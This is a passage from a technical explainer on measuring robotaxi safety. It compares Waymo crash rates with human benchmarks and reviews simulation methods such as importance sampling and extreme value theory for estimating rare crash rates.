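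The last step is to adjust for where the fleet drives. As in Popov's model, the analyst takes a weighted average, here of human crash rates in small areas of the city, using the fleet's share of miles in each area as the weight. Suppose human drivers in the example fleet's city have 5 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles in the centre and 1.25 elsewhere, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their city-wide average is 2. If the robotaxi fleet does three-fifths of its driving in the centre, its benchmark should be 3.5. An analyst who used the city-wide average would judge a fleet with 2.5 crashes per 10 million miles to be more dangerous than human drivers, when it is safer.

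Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If the difference is because Waymo drives more at night, the human benchmark is too low.

### The serious-injury result

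The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the study sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the method to nearly five times as many miles.

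Over that longer distance, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, a 95 percent reduction. Together with its city rates, these figures imply 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The city figures do not add up exactly because Waymo rounds its rates.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
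|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 million | 57.9 | 3 |

Three crashes is a small number, so the true rate could be far from the observed one. The usual 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.62, the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, to 8.77, the average at which three or fewer would. Dividing these averages by the mileage gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 serious-injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. If the benchmark is right, Waymo's cars have between 85 and 99 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

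This interval covers only chance variation in Waymo's count. Chance adds almost no uncertainty to the human benchmark, because human drivers cover billions of miles, but the interval leaves out any other error in the benchmark. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the true human rate to fall to the top of Waymo's interval. Alternatively, Waymo would have to have missed about 40 serious crashes. The mismatch in how Waymo identifies serious injuries could plausibly account for a few missed crashes, but not 40.

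In the example fleet's units, Waymo's interval is 0.02 to 0.32 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles, well below the claimed limit of one. The example fleet's definition also includes people who spend a night in hospital without an incapacitating injury and people hurt when a car brakes hard, so Waymo's rate would probably be somewhat higher under that definition.

Less severe crashes are common enough to show which kinds the cars avoid. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected from the human-driver benchmark.

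| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The pedestrian and cyclist figures partly address Koopman's concern that a good average could hide a group that is worse off. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, mainly because the cars avoid so many crashes of other types.

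### A separate count by insurers' researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own study with a different method. In it, Teoh and colleagues read the robotaxi companies' crash descriptions and removed the crashes that a human driver would not have reported, instead of assuming how many crashes people fail to report.

They began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded those that happened on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each answer. They answered yes or maybe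 for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Waymo and human drivers divide their miles differently among the cities, but weighting the human rate by Waymo's miles in each city only changes the reduction to 67 percent.

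The judgement about what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the paper's check on it is less reassuring than the paper suggests. Its percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 it classed as possibly reportable. About half of the 180 had been classed as too minor. The paper concludes that its method is conservative, but these numbers suggest that the method undercounts Waymo's reportable incidents, unless police are more likely to get involved in a minor incident when it includes a robotaxi. The effect is small, since raising Waymo's count in proportion would reduce its advantage from 68 percent to about 64 percent.

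The differences between cities are much larger. The table compares the IIHS results with the human injury-crash rates used in the two studies. Waymo's rates here exclude its correction for unreported crashes.

| Area | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers (IIHS) | Human injury crashes per million miles (IIHS) | The same rate in Waymo's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 1.33 | 1.33 |
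| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 1.27 | 4.56 |
| Austin | 3% higher | 1.42 | 2.21 |

The Austin result means little because Waymo had only two crashes there in about half a million miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes where human drivers would have had 38. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction there could be anywhere between 4 and 58 percent.

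The two studies' human crash rates are almost identical for Phoenix and Los Angeles, although the studies drew on different years and defined the areas differently. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as IIHS's. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mostly in the city itself and weights its benchmark towards the districts where it drives most. Dense city streets have more crashes, so Waymo's figure is probably closer to the right one. But location may not explain all of a difference this large, and the difference affects the overall comparison because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers.

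The main result holds despite this doubt. Dividing San Francisco's share of the expected crashes by 3.6 lowers the total from 58 to about 34, and Waymo's 3 crashes would still be 91 percent fewer. Excluding San Francisco, Waymo had one serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about 25.

IIHS's benchmark has a weakness too, because the human drivers' crashes tended to happen on faster streets than Waymo's. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45, compared with a fifth of the human drivers'. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder, so the streets, rather than the software, may explain some of the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes that the study found.

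### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from both organisations helped to write *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for such comparisons. It followed a January 2024 meeting in Washington of experts from universities, insurers and the car industry. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and "retrospective" means that the studies cover driving that has already happened. According to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024), the checklist should also help readers judge the quality of a study.

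One of its main recommendations is to reconcile the different rules under which companies and human drivers report crashes. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system drives a million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. The first reduces crashes per mile by a quarter and the second by half, even though both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do.

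Waymo has published an assessment of its method against the checklist, and work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard. Analysts who use a checklist can be required to explain their choices, but they can still choose differently. People who had agreed on this checklist produced two very different benchmarks for San Francisco.

### Crashes that the robotaxi did not cause

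On 19 January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, killing one person. One of the stopped cars was an empty Waymo. In July 2026, people in New York were still disputing whether the crash should count in Waymo's record.

Under its published definition, Waymo counts every crash in which something hits its car in traffic, whoever is to blame, and records the worst injury to anyone involved. That is the right rule for this comparison because the human benchmark includes many similar crashes. When a speeding driver hits a line of waiting cars, the police list the waiting cars in the report too, and each of them adds to the human rate.

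Leaving out blameless crashes for Waymo but not for human drivers would badly distort the result. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes. Comparing only those 10 with all human crashes would raise the reduction from 68 to 95 percent. For a fair comparison, someone would have to judge 900,000 human crash records in the same way.

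Insurance claims are a practical alternative because third-party liability claims depend on who was responsible, for both human drivers and robotaxis. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results as 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo's advantage is therefore large whether or not the comparison accounts for fault.

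Waymo's crash data do not support the opposite suspicion, that robotaxis cause crashes for which others get the blame. Koopman and Widen imagine such a fleet, which other drivers keep rear-ending. In the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, although the sample of 13 crashes is too small to rule out an equal rate. In Waymo's own data, the number of front-to-rear injury crashes was about half what was expected.

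Neither study covers a crash in which the robotaxi stops suddenly, the driver behind swerves, and two other cars collide. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police records do not list untouched vehicles. It also leaves out crashes involving its legally parked cars. Both exclusions make the comparison consistent, but they leave some of the effects of robotaxis on traffic unmeasured.

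### What the same miles show about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed in a test with no deaths, but after the San Francisco crash Waymo can't claim that its miles were free of deaths.

The IIHS data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles the study covered. It had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of the same record.

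Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. If the San Francisco crash was Waymo's only fatal one, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 1.8 percent chance of a record this good. That chance rises to 6 percent if two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, and to 15 percent if all three were. The evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers is thus statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if no more than one of the three was fatal.

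The New York dispute matters much more for deaths than for serious injuries. Removing the San Francisco crash would change the serious-injury count from 3 to 2, against an expected 58, which hardly affects the conclusion. But it could reduce the number of fatal crashes from one to zero, which would make the evidence on deaths look about seven times stronger. An analyst who removed the crash would also have to remove equivalent human crashes from the benchmark.

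These figures are only a guide, because the IIHS benchmark includes many roads that are faster than those Waymo normally uses. A fleet with 95 percent fewer serious injuries very likely has fewer deaths too, but the size of that reduction is still unknown. The surface-street comparison also doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo now carries passengers too.

### Empty cars, newer cars and remote help

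A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, while robotaxis often drive empty. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026 without a rider. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was inside.

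To put an upper limit on this effect, suppose half of Waymo's miles were empty and an analyst ignores those miles but still counts every injury crash, including those of the empty cars. This doubles Waymo's injury-crash rate, which is the most that permanently occupied cars could have had if an empty car is never more likely than an occupied one to be in an injury crash. The doubled rate would still be 64 percent below the human rate, and the serious-injury rate, also doubled, would be 90 percent below. Airbags provide another check, because Waymo's go off whether or not anyone is in the car. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle is also 82 percent below the benchmark.

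Whether to remove the effect of empty cars on injury counts depends on the question. A city that wants fewer injuries benefits when a car has nobody in it to be hurt, though the benefit shrinks if empty cars add traffic. That benefit is irrelevant to a passenger who wants to know how safe the ride is.

Part of Waymo's advantage could also come from driving newer cars. The insurance study tested this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so newer vehicles explain only a small part of the difference. The crash data are also ageing, as Waymo's benchmark files from 2025 were still labelled 2022. If human crash rates had fallen by a tenth since then, the number of expected crashes would drop from 58 to 52.

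The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which matters if the legal standard is a careful and competent driver. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver in simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

Waymo's cars sometimes send requests to staff at a remote centre for help interpreting a situation. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for such help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The crash rate therefore describes the cars and the remote staff together. This combined rate is what matters to people on the street, but it would not necessarily hold for an operator with the same software and fewer or less experienced staff. The rate is also an average over every software version since 2020, so it does not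 describe the next version, even though most of the miles are recent.

### Who does the counting

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and it collects the mileage, writes the first report of each crash, develops the method and publishes the findings. It also publishes the crash list with NHTSA's report numbers, and the miles and human-driver data for each small area, so anybody can repeat the calculation. Waymo discloses mistakes in its release notes, including one 2024 download that wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no reported injury.

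This openness doesn't rule out missing reports. Another robotaxi company, Cruise, settled with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But a serious injury is hard to hide from the police, the victim and the press, and Waymo would have had to hide dozens to produce its result. The independent IIHS study is more reassuring because its researchers classified the crashes themselves, although they still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

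Companies other than Waymo publish few mileage figures or none, and no national rule requires them to. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can therefore calculate how often those companies' vehicles crash. A crash count without mileage can mislead badly. For example, Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

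*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and so can be done for every company that reports to NHTSA. If an unusually large share of a company's crashes are collisions at intersections, for example, engineers know to examine how its vehicles handle intersections. But the share can be large either because the company has many such collisions or because it has few crashes of other kinds.

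Waymo's record is not evidence of how safe its competitors are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, using mileage that both companies had reported to Californian regulators. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise had a much higher one over about three-quarters of a million miles.

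Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. Without mileage, crash counts can't be compared with human crash rates. Zoox, for example, had ten crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person might have reported to the police, including crashes in supervised driving. That would match the human rate if its cars had driven about 2.5 million miles, but would be twice the human rate if they had driven half as far.

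## Estimating rare accidents from scenarios and simulation

Crash counts come too late for some decisions, such as whether to release a new software version. To estimate an accident rate in advance, developers split driving into short situations, work out how often each arises, and use simulation to find how often the car would crash in it.

### A sum over scenarios

A scenario is a described traffic situation that testers can replay or vary, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. If a list of scenarios covers all the driving a fleet does, its accident rate is a sum:

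accident rate = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Here f is how often a scenario occurs per mile, and c is the chance of an accident each time. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the same sum in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) to find the chance of failure in a randomly chosen scenario. Popov's sum also has this form, but each term covers an operating condition, such as rain or darkness, rather than an event lasting a few seconds.

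With invented numbers, the example fleet's sum might look like this:

| Scenario | Occurrences per 10 million miles | Chance of a serious-injury crash each time | Crashes per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in closely | 200,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.1 |
| An oncoming car turns across the path | 50,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 0.2 |
| A pedestrian steps out between parked vehicles | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
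| Anything else | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The listed scenarios add up to 0.5 crashes, half the claimed limit. The fleet meets its claim only if all other scenarios together add less than another 0.5.

Developers estimate scenario frequencies from recorded traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recordings and measured the gap and the difference in speed between the vehicles. Such recordings mostly show traffic among human drivers, but a robotaxi that leaves a longer gap ahead than they do will probably meet more cut-ins.

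To estimate the chance of an accident in a driving scenario, testers run it many times with different speeds, reactions and gaps between vehicles. They have to weight each result by how often those conditions occur on the road. A tester who tries mostly short gaps and takes an unweighted average will overestimate the chance of an accident.

### Situations nobody listed

Under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), developers need enough evidence that the dangerous situations they don't know about add only an acceptable risk, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) explains. But the review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found no automated scenario generator that could cover the real world completely, and no objective way to distinguish known scenarios from unknown ones.

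Analysts can at least estimate how common the unlisted situations are. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets until they own every coupon in a set, with scenario categories as the coupons. If a category makes up a share p of all situations, the chance that it is missing from N recorded situations is about e^(−pN). A collection of 100,000 situations would therefore have at least a 95 percent chance of including any given category that makes up more than 3 in 100,000. A somewhat larger collection is needed for the same chance of including all such categories.

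Many rarer categories could still add up to a large share. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating their total, which he credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next situation belongs to an unseen category is roughly the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of situations recorded. If the example fleet records 100,000 unusual situations in a year, and 50 categories have a single example, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about 1 in 2,000. The fleet should then expect about 50 such situations in the following year.

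This gives the frequency of unlisted situations but not the chance that one leads to a serious-injury crash. To stay within its remaining allowance of 0.5, the fleet may have such a crash in at most 1 percent of the 50. Nobody can simulate situations that nobody has thought of, so the best available evidence is how the car handled the 50 it met only once. If none of them led to a serious injury, the assessor can be 95 percent confident only that the chance is below about 6 percent, which allows three crashes a year. The failure-free mileage formula gives the same limit for 10 million crash-free miles without using scenarios, so the scenario method gains nothing for unlisted situations.

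The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the categories. If the categories are broad, the two fitters with their plasterboard fall under "pedestrian crosses between parked vehicles", which everyone has listed, so the collection looks complete. But a tester who varies only the pedestrian's speed and starting point will never generate that case.

### Why plain simulation is slow

In plain simulation, also called naive Monte Carlo, the program generates traffic at random in its natural proportions, and the tester counts the crashes. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number of runs needed for a relative standard error ε when the event has probability p:

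N ≈ 1 / (p·ε²)

If a serious-injury crash happens once per 10 million miles, estimating the crash rate with a 10 percent standard error requires a billion simulated miles, enough for about 100 crashes. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 10,000 simulated cars running in real time would need about seven months. The developer would have to repeat this for each new software version, and almost all the computing would go into uneventful driving.

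### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. After n runs, the estimate is

chance of a crash ≈ (1/n) × [sum over the runs that crashed of P(x)/q(x)]

Suppose that when a car merges in front of the robotaxi, the gap is very short in one merge in 1,000. The robotaxi crashes in 1 percent of the short-gap merges and never in the others, so the true rate is one crash per 100,000 merges. Plain simulation would need 10 million runs to produce about 100 crashes. A tester who makes the gap very short in half the runs needs only 20,000 runs. Each crash then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, so 100 crashes count as 0.2 of a crash in 20,000 merges, which matches the true rate.

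Now suppose that a further 1 in 1,000 merging vehicles is towing a low trailer, which the robotaxi sometimes overlooks, and that 3 percent of these merges end in a crash. The true rate is now four crashes per 100,000 merges. The tester hasn't thought about trailers, and they appear in only 1 of every 100,000 runs of the altered simulation. In 20,000 runs, the chance of seeing a trailer crash is 0.6 percent. The tester will therefore almost always see about 100 short-gap crashes and no trailer crashes, calculate a standard error of about 10 percent, and report about a quarter of the true rate.

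In the rare case where a trailer crash occurs, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 500 crashes per 100,000 merges. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average exactly to the true rate over all possible attempts, but here each individual estimate would be far from that rate.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved a general version of this for a normally distributed variable with two failure regions. A tester who samples around only one of them will very probably get an estimate that is too low, and won't be able to tell from the observed error. In an example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), the estimate is about 46 percent too low. The paper describes this as arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right.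 It wouldn't be acceptable for the example fleet, which would pass with an estimated rate of 0.8 when its true rate was 1.5.

The tester can partly fix this by drawing some runs from ordinary traffic, an approach that *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls a defensive mixture. If half the 20,000 runs came from ordinary traffic, no weight could exceed 2, and about ten runs would include a trailer. The tester would still have a 74 percent chance of seeing no trailer crash, but the cap on weights would make it possible to calculate a trustworthy upper limit on the crash rate.

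Arief and colleagues also aim for an upper limit on the probability of failure. They train a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, even if it also encloses some harmless cases, and then estimate the probability that a case falls inside it. The guarantee holds if making the conditions worse never turns a crash into a safe outcome. That is plausible when worse conditions mean shorter gaps or higher speeds, but not when a software bug appears only at one particular distance.

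### Programs that learn where the danger is

Testers seldom know beforehand which situations to make more common in simulation. The cross-entropy method finds them by simulating ordinary traffic, picking out the most dangerous runs, shifting the sampling towards them, and repeating with the new sampling.

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained models of the other five drivers on recorded traffic and measured danger by the shortest time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if they continued as they were. The learned sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events per run as plain simulation. That figure excludes the runs used for learning, of which there were 500,000 in the main tuning experiment, compared with 100,000 for the estimate itself.

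They compared the two methods at eight danger thresholds, four for each of two driving programs. In seven of the eight, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the best plain estimate, and in two of those cases the gap was about two and a half standard errors. The thresholds share the same runs, so these are not eight independent results, but one would expect this pattern if the learned sampling had missed some kinds of danger. They don't discuss this possibility. In later tests with a different simulation, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found directly that the cross-entropy method produced too few of some failures and too many of a rare one. A diffusion model, the type of neural network used in many image generators, matched the true mix of failures better.

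The estimate also becomes less reliable in longer and busier scenes, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every manoeuvre in it. If the sampling makes each of 100 manoeuvres 10 percent more likely, the run's weight is about 1/14,000. When many vehicles choose a manoeuvre ten times a second, the weights soon differ so much that a handful of runs determine the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid this by changing the simulated traffic as little as possible. All the drivers behave as people do in recorded traffic, except that one selected vehicle occasionally makes a hostile move. A neural network learns by trial and error when that vehicle should make such a move and with what probability. The program removes from the training data every moment when no crash was near, which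 in one training experiment was more than 99 percent of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, with tests 400 metres long, plain simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent. Simulation with the learned traffic needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The learned traffic caused a crash in one test in 300, compared with one in 6 million in ordinary traffic, so each of its crashes counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash in ordinary traffic. For 25-kilometre trips, it reduced the number of tests needed about 940-fold. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other.

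One variant of the training, in which the network learned only from the traffic it was itself generating, underestimated the crash rate, even though the number of crashes rose during training as if the method were improving. Feng and colleagues instead adopted a version that learns from a fixed and more varied mixture of traffic, and its estimate agreed with plain simulation. They could check this because plain simulation was slow but still feasible. It would not be feasible for a much safer car, or for estimating the rate of serious injuries instead of all crashes.

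Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue more generally that almost all the data a developer collects contain no information about dangerous events, because these events are rare and driving involves a huge number of variables. Under simplifying assumptions, if one moment in a million is critical, the variance of each training step is at least a million times what it would be with only the critical moments. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because critical moments become rarer. Liu and Feng suggest training on more rare-event data, building models that can generalise from few examples as learner drivers do, and preventing dangerous situations in the first place. Prevention would save lives but leave even fewer events from which to measure the risk.

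In October 2026, members of the same Michigan group published a test of Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a simulated urban route. After about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found unreported faults. On a small roundabout, when another car edged in at a particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and then stayed where it was. The developers fixed this fault.

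This is a good demonstration of finding faults but a weak test of the statistics. Plain simulation of a system that crashes every 330 miles would reach a 10 percent standard error after 33,000 miles, so importance sampling isn't needed to show that such a car is dangerous. The difficult case is a car close to the limit. How well the sampling works then also depends on how closely the car resembles the stand-in that testers used to train the traffic. Feng and colleagues found that their traffic still worked on a second driving model without retraining. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) proposes learning the difference between the stand-in and the real car during the test.

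### Finding failures without a rate

Many test programmes don't try to estimate an accident rate. Waymo checks that its car has the skills it needs by using a library of situations in which the car has to respond to someone else's mistake. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) states that these scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. The Michigan group's *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) separates the two purposes by proposing a pass-or-fail test of driving skills, followed by an estimate of the crash rate in realistic traffic.

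Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk, but the testers had deliberately chosen more of the difficult cases, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often it would hit pedestrians in a city. A Tesla with the company's driver-assistance software passed all ten of its cases on the track, but that result is statistically compatible with failing a quarter of such cases. Liu and colleagues present the Tesla test only as a demonstration of the procedure.

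In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a car cutting in front of a commercial self-driving truck and added random errors to the truck's measurement of its position. None of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision. They then tried two search programs, with 300 runs each. One learned by trial and error which measurement errors lead to a crash, and it caused a crash in 94.6 percent of its runs. The other used a diffusion model and caused crashes in nine runs, or about 3 percent.

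The more successful program repeated one pattern of errors, which was much less likely to occur than the errors the diffusion model found. Four of the nine crashes the diffusion model found were unavoidable because the truck could not physically brake hard enough. None of these percentages is a crash rate. The 2,000 plain runs put an upper limit on the crash rate of about 0.15 percent of cut-ins, at 95 percent confidence and under the assumed measurement errors. At that limit, the 200,000 close cut-ins in the example fleet's table could still include about 300 crashes.

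Finding a failure helps most when the failure would have happened often. Zhao and colleagues compare tests spread evenly over a list of scenarios with tests drawn in the proportions found in ordinary driving. Neither approach is always better. Suppose a car has one bug that causes a failure in one of every 10,000 driving situations, and the developer can run 1,000 tests over 100 types of scenario. If the bug occurs only in a type that makes up 0.1 percent of driving, and causes a failure in one in ten of those situations, the even spread has a 65 percent chance of finding it, compared with 10 percent for natural proportions. If it occurs only in a type that makes up a fifth of driving, and causes a failure in one in 2,000 of those situations, natural proportions still have a 10 percent chance of finding it, but the even spread has only a 0.5 percent chance.

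This is also why Zhao and colleagues reject coverage as a stopping rule. The size of the cells in a grid of speeds, gaps and weather types is arbitrary, and testing every cell doesn't give a crash rate. They would stop testing when the estimated residual risk is acceptable. That is surely the right rule, but it requires developers to estimate how often situations occur and account for unlisted ones, which coverage measures let them ignore.

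### Extrapolating from near misses

Åsljung and colleagues estimated collision rates from near misses using extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

The analyst chooses a threshold u, such as a time to collision of 1.4 seconds, and collects every encounter that falls below it. The theory says that, for a sufficiently extreme threshold, the amounts by which the encounters pass it should follow a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ (xi), which the analyst fits to the data. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero, so

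chance of a crash per near miss = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−u/σ) if ξ is zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the final step, which is to scale the crash risk from the hours observed up to a full year.

Suppose the example fleet has 1,000 near misses in 10 million miles, with a threshold of 1.4 seconds and a scale of 0.2 seconds. The predicted number of crashes, of any severity, depends heavily on the shape:

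| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes per 10 million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 |

With 1,000 near misses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.03, so the data can't reliably distinguish the middle row from either of the others. An arbitrary choice of threshold can also bias the result, according to *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025), which estimates the threshold from the data along with the curve.

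Robotaxis are useful for this work because their sensors record every vehicle around them. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), Anis and colleagues used Waymo's sensor data from six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, taking the shortest time to collision for each pair of vehicles that came into conflict. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), they have since extended the method to whole road corridors and to near misses between vehicles and road infrastructure. These studies estimate a road's risk from moment to moment, which is a different task from certifying a car.

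The assumption that matters most for a self-driving car is that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for a driver who brakes a little later each time until they crash. It is less reasonable for the car in the shopping street, which failed to recognise the fitters at all. Thousands of well-handled near misses with visible pedestrians would provide little evidence about that kind of failure. Even a perfect extrapolation would give only the rate of collisions, not the rate of serious injuries.

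### Whether the simulator is right

A simulator can estimate a failure rate precisely, but that rate may differ from the rate on the road. To check how well the estimate applies, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the failure rate in simulation with the rate in a sample of real driving, and accepting the simulator if there is sufficient confidence that the two are close enough.

In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulations, a rate of 2.25 percent. The testers want 95 percent confidence that the two estimates lie within 2 percentage points of each other, but the data support only 83 percent confidence. Running more simulations raises this to 91 percent. After engineers improve the simulator, its near-miss rate rises to 2.9 percent and it meets the 95 percent requirement. The testers then run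 50,000 simulations and estimate the near-miss rate at between 2.7 and 3.0 percent.

That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with anything from about 2 to 5 percent, and more simulation can't change that. The comparison also can't test how well a simulator predicts crashes. Neither 500 real scenarios nor a few thousand simulated ones would normally include a crash, so almost any simulator would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and its development. They add that missing crashes is a much worse error than inventing them, because invented crashes waste engineers' time while missed ones can get people killed.

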